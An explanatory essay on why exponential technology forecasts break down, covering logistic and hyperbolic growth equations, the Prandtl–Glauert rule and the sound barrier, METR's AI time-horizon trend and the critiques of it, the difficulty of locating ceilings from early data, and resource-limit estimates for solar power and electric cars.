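# Why Exponential Technology Forecasts Break Down: Saturation, Diminishing Returns and Phase Transitions

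## Exponential trends and the equations behind them

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in every period. Many technologies have improved in this way for decades. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. On a chart whose vertical scale rises in multiples of ten, this growth appears as a straight line, which forecasters usually extend. But the percentage stays steady only while the process behind the growth keeps working in the same way. An equation is the most exact way to describe that process.

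### Growth in proportion to size

The equation behind exponential growth is

dA/dt = kA

where A is the quantity, dA/dt is the rate at which it changes, and k is a constant. Double A, and the growth per year doubles too. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of an animal population, for which k is the birth rate minus the death rate. (Ord's own subject is AI systems that help to build better AI systems, but the equations apply to anything that grows.)

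The solution is A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. The doubling time is ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k. With k = 0.35 per year, A doubles about every two years. The doubling time does not depend on A, so growing from 1,000 to 2,000 takes as long as growing from 1 to 2.

Strict proportion is a special case. Economists allow for others by raising A to a power r:

dA/dt = kA^r

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). When r is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = 1/2, A grows roughly as the square of time. When r equals 1, the rate is the constant k and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the rate rises with A and each doubling takes less time than the last. With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on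 never adds up to more than 1. This is called hyperbolic growth, and the date at which A would become infinite is its finite-time singularity. A 1960 equation for world population was hyperbolic.

Here are the three cases side by side, all starting from A = 1 with k = 0.1 per year:

| Years elapsed | r = 1/2 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
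| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | −1 |

For two years the columns are almost the same. By year 9 the hyperbolic one is four times the exponential one, and in year 10 it is infinite. The −1 in the last row is the value the formula gives after this singularity. Kadanoff (1997), in *Singularities and Blowups*, works through the same equation with the concentration of a pollutant as the growing quantity, and points out that after the singularity the formula gives a negative concentration, which makes no sense.

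### Adding a ceiling

Most things that grow eventually get in their own way. Animals run short of food, and a new product runs short of people who do not yet own one. The simplest way to put this into the equation is to let the growth rate fall in proportion to how full the available room is. If K is the ceiling, the highest level that conditions allow, then k becomes k(1 − A/K), and the equation becomes

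dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

This is the logistic equation, which adds a crowding term to the exponential equation. When A is a thousandth of K, the crowding term is a thousandth of the growth term, too small to notice. When A reaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. The resulting S-curve starts out nearly exponential, steepens until A is half of K (the inflection point), and then flattens as A approaches K.

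How far does an S-curve fall below the exponential that it first resembled? The answer is unusually neat. The solution of the logistic equation is

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t_m)))

where t_m is the date of the midpoint. Long before the midpoint the 1 in the denominator is negligible beside the other term, and the curve is simply Ke^(k(t − t_m)), a pure exponential. Divide the full solution by that exponential and the ratio comes out as 1 − A/K. The shortfall is therefore exactly A/K, the fraction of the ceiling already reached. (Many texts write N for the quantity, and N/K for the fraction.) At one hundredth of the ceiling the S-curve is 1% below the exponential, at a tenth it is 10% below, and at the midpoint it is at half the exponential's height.

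Suppose a technology doubled every two years in its early days and is now at a tenth of its ceiling. The exponential forecast is only 10% off, which is less than the scatter in many data sets. The technology will reach half its ceiling in 6.3 years. After another 6.3 years, it will be at 90% of its ceiling, while the exponential forecast will be at nine times the ceiling, too high by a factor of ten.

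### Fitted curves and governing equations

Much forecasting uses no equation for the process. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies that extrapolate trends in technology. It describes the usual procedure as fitting a line or curve to past data and extending it forward, and notes that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. A good fit to the past is not enough to make a curve suitable for the future, because the curve relates A only to the date, which does not cause A to grow. A governing equation instead relates the growth of A to its present size and its inputs, which can change and which a forecaster can check.

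In a hypothetical example, a measure of battery performance has risen by 20% a year. One explanation is that each improvement helps to produce the next, so performance (A) grows at a rate proportional to its current level (dA/dt = kA). Another is that each dollar of research buys the same amount of improvement and research budgets have risen by 20% a year. Both explanations produce the same curve, so fitting it cannot show which is correct. If budgets were then frozen, the first explanation predicts that performance would keep growing by 20% a year and reach 6.2 times its level at the freeze after ten years. The second predicts only about three times that level, because performance would gain the same absolute amount each year.

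Every governing equation has a domain of validity, the range of conditions in which it describes the real process well. Ord is not troubled by this, nor are most physicists, and I think they are right. An equation can be very useful within a limited domain, provided it does better there than equally simple equations.

An exponential equation is valid over a range of conditions, not dates, and the width of that range depends on how much error the user can tolerate. For an S-curve, someone who can tolerate a 1% error can use the equation until the quantity reaches 1% of its ceiling, and someone who can tolerate a 10% error can use it up to 10%.

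The exponential equation contains no carrying capacity K, and its solution stays finite at every date, so the mathematics doesn't show when the equation stops applying. A hyperbolic equation is more helpful in this one respect, because its solution becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord observes that physicists often treat such a singularity as a sign that a model must break down. The equation can't hold beyond that date, and it actually fails earlier.

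### How an equation fails

The crowding term in the logistic equation is the standard example of a neglected term that grows. The exponential equation was always an approximation because it leaves this term out. The omission hardly matters while A is small, but it becomes serious as A increases because the crowding term grows as A² while the growth term increases only as A. Restoring the crowding term corrects the equation.

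A forecast can also fail because a supposed constant changes. Kadanoff's pollutant grows exponentially as long as its growth rate is fixed. If the growth rate instead rises in proportion to the concentration, the same equation becomes the hyperbolic one. A changing growth rate need not lead to an infinity, though. Ord considers a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would increase more than a thousandfold in the first year and outgrow any exponential in the long run, but it would be finite at every date. The outcome depends on whether k changes with time or with A itself, so a forecaster who sees k changing needs a second equation for k.

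Finally, the system may enter a regime that needs a new equation because no small correction to the old one is enough. Kadanoff describes a thread of liquid that thins until it snaps. The equations for the thread reach a singularity when it breaks, and afterwards there are two separate pieces of liquid, whose motion depends on conditions at the newly formed surfaces. Phase transitions, such as the freezing of water, are another example of this kind of change.

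These failures overlap. The logistic equation, for example, can be written either as exponential growth with an extra term or as growth at a rate that gradually falls. Distinguishing the failures is useful mainly because it helps the forecaster know what to look for: an effect that has so far been too small to matter, a parameter that has begun to change, or a condition under which the process would work differently.

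### The Prandtl–Glauert rule

In one case from aerodynamics, engineers know the equation, the term it left out and what happened next. Until the Second World War, aircraft designers generally treated air as if its density never changed. Anderson, in *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier*, calls this reasonable for flight up to about 350 miles per hour. In the 1920s, the British aerodynamicist Hermann Glauert published a correction for higher speeds. Ludwig Prandtl had derived the same correction in Germany a few years earlier but had not published it.

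The Prandtl–Glauert rule estimates the pressure coefficient on a wing, which measures how much the pressure there differs from that of the undisturbed air. It multiplies the value from constant-density theory by 1/√(1 − M²), where M, the Mach number, is the flight speed divided by the speed of sound. At M = 0.3 the factor is 1.05, so designers of slow aircraft could ignore the correction. At M = 1 the factor and the predicted lift are both infinite. Fitzpatrick (2016), in *Linearized Subsonic Flow*, calls this result impossible and says the rule is accurate only up to about M = 0.8.

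The explanation lies in a term that the rule drops. The full equation for the flow is hard to solve because it contains products of unknown velocities. The rule rests on the assumption that a thin wing disturbs the air only slightly, so that products of small disturbances are negligible. The lecture notes *Derivation of the Small Disturbance Potential Flow Equation* keep track of what this removes. One of the coefficients in the equation is proportional to

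1 − M² − (γ + 1)M²s

where s is the extra speed of the air at a given point, as a fraction of the speed of flight, and γ is a property of the gas, equal to 1.4 for air. The rule keeps 1 − M² and drops the rest. Suppose that the air over the wing moves 5% faster than the aircraft does, so that s = 0.05:

| M | Factor in the rule | Term kept | Term dropped | Dropped as a share of kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
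| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.011 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 0.36 | 0.077 | 21% |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 0.098 | 0.108 | 111% |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 0.020 | 0.118 | 590% |
| 1 | infinite | 0 | 0.120 | no limit |

The dropped term grows by only about half between M = 0.8 and M = 1, but it becomes decisive because the term beside it shrinks to zero. The problem is worse than the table shows, because under the rule s grows along with the pressure.

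Once the dropped term exceeds the kept one, the coefficient turns negative, which means the air over that part of the wing is moving faster than sound even though the aircraft is not. This happens at about M = 0.945 with s = 0.05, and at about M = 0.82 with s = 0.2, as over a thicker wing. Whether the simplified equation is valid therefore depends on the wing as well as the speed. The change of sign also changes the type of equation. Disturbances spread in every direction, including upstream, in subsonic flow but travel only downstream in supersonic flow.

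According to Anderson, the pocket of supersonic air ends in a shock wave, an extremely thin layer across which the pressure jumps. The shock makes the flow behind it separate from the wing, so lift falls and drag rises steeply. John Stack of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, measured this loss of lift in a wind tunnel, named it the "compressibility burble", and concluded in 1933 that the available theory was accurate enough only at speeds below it. The rule is therefore wrong about lift, which it predicts will grow without limit, and the theory behind it is wrong about drag, which Fitzpatrick shows it predicts will not increase.

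Stack and a colleague, Eastman Jacobs, photographed the shock waves in 1934. NACA's leading theorist, Theodore Theodorsen, dismissed them as an optical illusion because the air stream in the tunnel was slower than sound. But the air sped up as it flowed around the model, and there it reached supersonic speed. Stack, Lindsey and Littell later photographed the flow while measuring the pressure at 54 points on a wing section, which tied the pictures to the forces (*The Compressibility Burble and the Effect of Compressibility on Pressures and Forces*, 1938).

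The infinity disappears when the equation keeps the missing term. Spreiter reports in *Similarity Laws for Transonic Flow About Wings of Finite Span* that at exactly M = 1 the pressure coefficient on a long wing is finite and proportional to the wing's thickness to the power two-thirds, so halving the thickness reduces it by 37%. Fitzpatrick explains in *Small-Perturbation Theory* (2016) that the simple equation becomes usable again well above the speed of sound, because 1 − M² is again far from zero, but fails a second time at several times the speed of sound.

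The infinity at M = 1 thus marks where the equation fails, not a limit on how fast aircraft can fly. The public came to believe there was such a limit. In 1935 the British aerodynamicist W. F. Hilton showed a reporter a graph of drag shooting up "like a barrier" near the speed of sound, and the next morning's newspapers wrote of "the sound barrier". Most engineers did not believe this, Anderson writes, but they did not know how much the drag would rise or whether any engine could overcome it. The danger was real, and in November 1941 a test pilot died when a Lockheed P-38 would not pull out of a high-speed dive.

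NACA engineers had no usable theory and no reliable wind-tunnel data near Mach 1, so they measured the forces directly. They attached wings to bomb-like bodies and dropped them from a B-29, mounted small models in the fast air above the wing of a diving fighter, and fired other models on rockets. These tests supplied much of the data for the Bell X-1, which Chuck Yeager flew to Mach 1.06 on 14 October 1947 without violent shaking or loss of control. The equations for flight near the speed of sound remained unsolved until the 1970s, except for a few simple shapes.

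## What a fitted curve can and cannot show

The engineers who used the Prandtl–Glauert rule could check it against a fuller equation, but most technology forecasters can only fit a curve to past measurements. How much they can learn from the curve depends on what they measured and how much of the technology's growth the measurements cover.

### One record on two scales

Chess players, human or computer, have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

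Suppose the best chess program gains 50 rating points a year. Its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, rising by a third every year and doubling every 2.4 years. Some papers say that chess programs, unlike other kinds of AI, improve only linearly. Ord replies that the same record could equally well be described as exponential.

Neither scale is the correct one. A forecaster does best to plot the quantity a decision depends on, then check whether the conclusion also holds on the other scale, because the claim that progress is speeding up often does not.

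Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line, but it cannot remove an infinity. If a program's odds became infinite on some date, its Elo rating would too. Other changes of scale can remove one. Imagine a machine that does 90% of its tasks correctly and improves by one percentage point a year:

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
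| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column follows dA/dt = 0.01A², the hyperbolic equation with r = 2, which has a finite-time singularity in year 10. But the machine just stops making mistakes that year. Engineers use a version of this measure, the mean time between failures, for all kinds of equipment.

Ord calls such an infinity a coordinate singularity, a physics term for an infinity that comes from how something is measured. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact of his coordinates. (The infinity at the centre of the black hole remains when the coordinates change.) Infinite lift on a wing is impossible, so an equation that predicts it is faulty, whereas an infinite time between failures just means that no failures occur.

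### METR's time horizon

The most disputed trend in AI uses a measure of roughly this kind. METR, a research nonprofit, tests what AI models can do without help. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts each task several times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

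The time horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone, and models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

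In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Ord compares the time horizon to a mean time between failures, and concludes that an AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at tasks like those in the tests, however long. Such an AI might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, which the tests do not cover.

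Equal steps on METR's chart may also stand for unequal gains. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

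They tested their version by hiding some families of tasks and predicting the results on them. It did better than a version of METR's method on all twelve of their scores. They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and rescaled the result, they got almost exactly METR's published horizons. The conversion into hours is less secure, especially beyond the longest existing tasks. Nobody knows whether a month-long task is as much harder than a week-long one as the current line implies.

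### Ceilings in the test

A test has its own upper limit. Once students score 98% on an exam, it can no longer measure how much more they are learning, and a chart of their marks goes flat. Any score capped at 100% will trace an S-curve if the students or machines being tested keep improving.

METR's measure has no fixed maximum, but the length of the available tasks limits what it can measure. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used in early 2026, only five take people 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR gives no precise figures above 16 hours. A forecaster who entered 16 hours for every stronger model would see a plateau caused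 by the limits of the test.

Estimates become fragile well before that point. METR estimated a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR instead replaced the model's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

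The human times are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the 228-task suite in January 2026, reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the lengths of the other 26. METR reckons that one estimate in five is wrong by a factor of more than four.

Changing the tasks also changed the trend. The horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023 when measured on the previous suite of 170 tasks, but every 131 days on the new suite. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. The two trends use mostly the same AI models.

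METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that calls for judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

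Scores can bunch together at the top of a test because the test is too easy or because the technology has levelled off. Giving the same models a harder test is the way to tell which. If their scores spread out again, the technology had not levelled off.

### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Suppose the measure is sound and the technology has a ceiling. The three quantities below start at 1 and at first double about every two years.

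| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 10 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 20 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 99.7 | 970 | 32,768 |

After six years the lowest curve is 6 or 7% below the exponential, and the middle one is less than 1% below. Measurement errors of 10% would hide both differences. A forecaster who doesn't know the growth rate in advance has even more trouble telling the curves apart, because a slightly different rate can account for the small early gaps. By year 20 the highest figure is eleven times the lowest.

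*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains the difficulty in general terms ("sigmoid" means S-curve). Early data contain plenty of information about the growth term but almost none about the crowding term, which the paper calls damping, and the reverse is true of late data.

In principle, three exact measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve, including its ceiling, but only if the process is known to be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues construct other S-curves that grow as pure exponentials until they reach half their ceiling, and only then slow down. For these curves, no amount of data from before the slowdown, however exact, could distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5.

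The first people to buy a new product are often enthusiasts, so their purchases may be a poor guide to what everyone else will do. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%, which differed in immunity and in how quickly infected people passed the disease on. Two quite different settings produced the same case numbers for 18 days before the curves separated sharply.

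They also tried a case that should have been easy, in which the true curve was logistic with a ceiling of 1. They took five measurements, the last at 27% of the ceiling, added random errors of about 0.05, and estimated the ceiling. Over 500 runs, the estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the correct growth rate. These results make the method look more accurate than it is, because they assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centered on the true value. The estimate from a single run would also be much less certain than the average of 500.

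Fits to real data tend to err by putting the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling close to twice the present level. For a logistic curve these are the same mistake, because the inflection point is at half the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think the damping will set in unusually early.

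Forecasters of world oil production had good data and a sound reason to expect a limit, since the amount of oil in the ground is finite, but they could not date it. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Other forecasters have predicted an imminent world peak ever since, while production has kept rising. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed paper predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide by the end of the pandemic, but there had been at least ten times as many by September 2021.

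Wagenvoort (2026) measured the likely size of the error by simulation in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis. For each stage of growth, Wagenvoort generated 10,000 logistic histories with a known ceiling, each with 50 yearly measurements and errors of roughly 10% in the early years, and then fitted S-curves to them in two ways.

One method assumes a ceiling K and replaces each measurement A with ln(A/(K − A)), which rises in a straight line if K is correct. It then searches for the K that leaves the smallest errors around a line. This method suits the kind of error in the simulated data. The other method, which is common in practice, fits an S-curve directly to the measurements by least squares. The table's third row gives results for the first method with a correction that Wagenvoort developed. Each figure is the estimated ceiling divided by the true one, for records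 that end when the technology is at 5% of its ceiling.

| Method | Median estimate | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through transformed data | 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.55 |
| Least squares on the original data | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |
| Straight line, with correction | about 1 | 0.6 to 1.25 |

With the first method, the typical fit put the ceiling at 40% of its true level and the inflection point seven years away, when it was actually ten years away. Both errors persisted until the data reached 30 to 40% of the ceiling. The estimated growth rate was about right from the beginning. An early fit can therefore support a forecast for the next few years and still be useless for estimating the ceiling.

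S-curve fits can overestimate a ceiling as well as underestimate it. In the least-squares row, the median estimate is too low, but a quarter of the estimates are at least twenty times too high. The average of many such fits would therefore be far above the real ceiling.

To make the correction, Wagenvoort simulates new histories with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short, and scales up the original estimate to match. The correction works well when the errors in the data have the form the method assumes, but nobody can be sure of that with real data. Larger errors also make it less reliable.

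### The S-curve forecast of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date of 9 February 2026.

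They also tried a two-part model, in which one curve for basic ability multiplies another for step-by-step reasoning. They compared the fits by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the curve and the data:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | 511.80 |
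| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,874.67 |

When horizons are measured in minutes, the single S-curve misses by about 5 minutes on a typical model (the square root of 27.37), and METR's exponential by about 18. This measure favors the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the horizon itself. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts equally at any level. In Ge and colleagues' fit, missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting twice the correct 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 adds only 29. Their curve therefore follows the latest few models closely but is little affected by the first five years, which provide most of the evidence for exponential growth.

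Ge and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They wrote that their comparison of errors was not fair, that they had judged every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their two-part model had more adjustable parameters than METR's line. They also called continued exponential growth plausible. They said they aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts were, not to produce a rigorous forecast of their own.

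A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the date of that point implies a height for the plateau. In the data Ge and colleagues used, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 109 minutes. Half the ceiling was therefore about 100 minutes, and the full ceiling about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

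METR's measurements passed that level almost at once:

| Model | Time horizon in hours | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau implied by the S-curve | 3.3 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3 to 66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was not among the 15 models, although METR had published a figure for it in December 2025. That figure alone would not have ruled out the plateau, because its interval includes the plateau. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, eleven days after the date on the paper. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval for that model whose lower end is well above 3.3 hours.

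Ge and colleagues used results from METR's older suite of tasks, while the later figures come from the newer one, on which recent models generally score higher. GPT-5's score rose the most, by 55%. Raising the plateau by the same 55% would put it at 5.2 hours, which is still too low, since it is just below the interval for Opus 4.6 and far below the one for Mythos Preview.

The two-part model with S-curves lasted a little longer. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off, so the early measurements were a weaker test of it. In November, METR found that exponential growth had continued, which also counts against this model, at least for the abilities METR can measure.

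But the exponential did not predict these results accurately either. In mid-January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast what the best horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but growth had recently looked faster, so Cotra settled on 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too low.

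Ge and colleagues were right that METR's data could not exclude a plateau. METR makes a related point in explaining why it does not fit S-curves. When the data cover only the left-hand side of the curve, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. This is a reason to distrust an exponential extended for many years. It is an equally good reason to distrust a forecast of a particular ceiling and date, even if the fitted curve has a small error on past data.

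### Benchmark tasks and real work

Other critics accept that the line on METR's chart is rising but doubt that it describes useful work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%, METR's trend implied that AI could complete tasks 33 times as long as those it completed inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

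METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks are self-contained, have clear goals, and produce results a computer can score. Much real work involves other people, unwritten background knowledge, and goals that are hard to check. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program applies a fixed test. The horizon also depends on the subject. METR estimates that it is 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because the models process images poorly.

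The exact ratios are less certain. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models, so he estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For the best models of September 2026, his estimate is a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. METR's 228-task suite could not have confirmed that figure because it had almost no tasks that long.

A gap in level and a gap in growth would also affect a forecast very differently. Suppose the horizon for real work is 40 times shorter than METR's but doubles just as fast. Forty is a little over five doublings, so real work would lag behind the chart by just under two years if the horizon doubles every 131 days, and by about three years if it doubles every seven months. Growth would still be exponential, though that is a long delay for a business plan.

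If the gap keeps widening, the two quantities follow different equations and METR's trend is no guide to real work. Naam believes this is happening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. Four months at one company is too short a record to establish this, but the claim is easy to check if AI companies keep publishing such figures.

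### Solar power and birth rates

A single failed forecast may just be bad luck, but two official bodies have repeatedly predicted that a trend was about to flatten. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists their forecasts alongside the S-curve of February 2026 as examples of predicting a slowdown too early.

Successive editions of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook* projected that new solar capacity would level off or even fall. Each time, installations kept growing at much the same rate, and the next projection started from a higher point but levelled off again. Wagenvoort cites several studies that found the same persistent underestimate, and notes that it can do lasting damage. Power stations and transmission lines stand for 30 to 50 years, so planners who build for a low forecast can hold back the technology it underestimated.

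The United Nations made a similar error in projecting falling birth rates. In countries where the rate was declining steadily, the UN kept projecting that the decline would soon slow. The rates continued to fall, and each new projection diverged from the data at a later date and a lower level. Birth rates cannot fall for ever, and South Korea's may recently have stopped falling, but the decline has continued in Colombia and Chile.

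Random errors would have been too high about as often as too low. A long series of errors on the same side points to a fault in the method, even after allowing for the many assumptions that successive editions share. Users can check for this pattern by plotting a forecaster's old projections and the actual outcome on the same chart. Anyone who predicts a turn every year will eventually be right about a trend that must turn, so being right in the end does not show that the method was sound.

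These examples from the essay were chosen because the forecasts failed, so they cannot show how often forecasters predict a plateau too early. Some trends do flatten, such as the airspeed record, which the same essay mentions. It rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour.

Correcting for past pessimism does not reveal the ceiling either. Wagenvoort applied the correction described above to solar power and obtained about 9,000 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, up from 1,852 in 2024, which would require growth of 30% a year. The IEA's 2023 pathway to net-zero emissions has 6,699 gigawatts in 2030. But the scatter in the solar data is about five times as large as in the main simulations, and Wagenvoort offers the result as an illustration of the method.

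For 2050, Wagenvoort used a different approach based on the growth of 120 past technologies as well as solar power's own record. The median forecast is about 80 petawatt-hours of solar energy a year, comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% interval runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours, a 36-fold range.

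## Estimating where a resource limit lies

A forecaster can learn almost nothing about a trend's ceiling from its early data, so the estimate has to come from other sources, such as a geological survey or a national budget. These figures are often rough, but a rough figure is enough if the trend is growing fast.

### The time to the ceiling

Let N₀ be the present level of the quantity and r its growth rate. (This r is the constant k of the exponential equation. Most work on resources calls it r.) The exponential N₀e^(rt) reaches the ceiling K when e^(rt) = K/N₀, and taking logarithms gives the time this takes:

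t = ln(K/N₀)/r

A technology at a thousandth of its ceiling would reach it in about ten doublings if growth stayed exponential at the current rate. If growth is logistic and starts that far below the ceiling, the technology will be only about halfway to the ceiling by then.

Because K appears inside a logarithm, large errors in it do little damage. If the true ceiling is ten times the estimate, the date moves by ln 10/r, or 3.3 doubling times:

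| Doubling time | Time to a ceiling 1,000 times the present level | Extra time if the ceiling is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 1.7 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 6.6 years |
| 20 years | 199 years | 66 years |

Errors in the growth rate r matter more, since halving r doubles the time to reach the ceiling. The ceiling may also grow. If it rises at rate g, the time becomes t = ln(K/N₀)/(r − g), where K is the ceiling today. With g at 3% a year, a trend growing at 35% takes 9% longer to reach the ceiling than if the ceiling were fixed, but a trend growing at 5% takes two and a half times as long.

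### Stocks, flows and shares

A stock is a fixed amount that people use up, such as the oil in a field. It limits the running total, so the forecaster needs the remaining amount, R, and present yearly use, P₀. If use grows at the rate r, adding up each year's use shows that the stock runs out after

t = ln(1 + rR/P₀)/r

Dividing R by P₀ gives the time at constant use, which can be several times longer than the time if use keeps growing. In practice, use peaks and then declines to zero rather than climbing until the last day, so yearly use traces a hump and the running total traces an S-curve. If that S-curve is logistic, use peaks when half the stock is gone.

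A flow renews itself but is available only at a limited rate, like the water in a river, the output of a power station or the heat a chip can shed. Growth that depends on a flow levels off and can stay level indefinitely. The forecaster needs to know how much the source can deliver and how much the technology uses at each level of performance. Demand can rise faster than performance, and if it rises as the fourth power, an exponential trend reaches the limit in a quarter of the time it would take if demand rose in proportion to performance.

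A share cannot exceed 100%, so its maximum is known in advance. Kleidon, Lesch and Conser (2025), in *Electricity in international comparison*, use this to study solar and wind power. They divide the electricity from solar and wind by the electricity from all other sources. Under logistic growth this ratio rises exponentially, and they find roughly that pattern in Germany, the EU, the United States, India and China. Total generation, which is the ceiling on solar and wind output, rose in China from just over 1,000 terawatt-hours a year in 2000 to more than 10,000 in 2024, but using shares removes the effect of this growth. Solar and wind might still level off below 100%, for example because of dark, windless weeks, but a ceiling of 60% would bring the slowdown forward by only 0.7 doubling times.

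*Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (Jung, Schröder and Timme, 2023) used the total number of passenger cars as the ceiling. The number of battery cars was doubling about every 15 months. Three growth models gave dates between 2027 and 2032 for battery cars to reach half of all cars in Germany. The estimate for Europe was about 2031.

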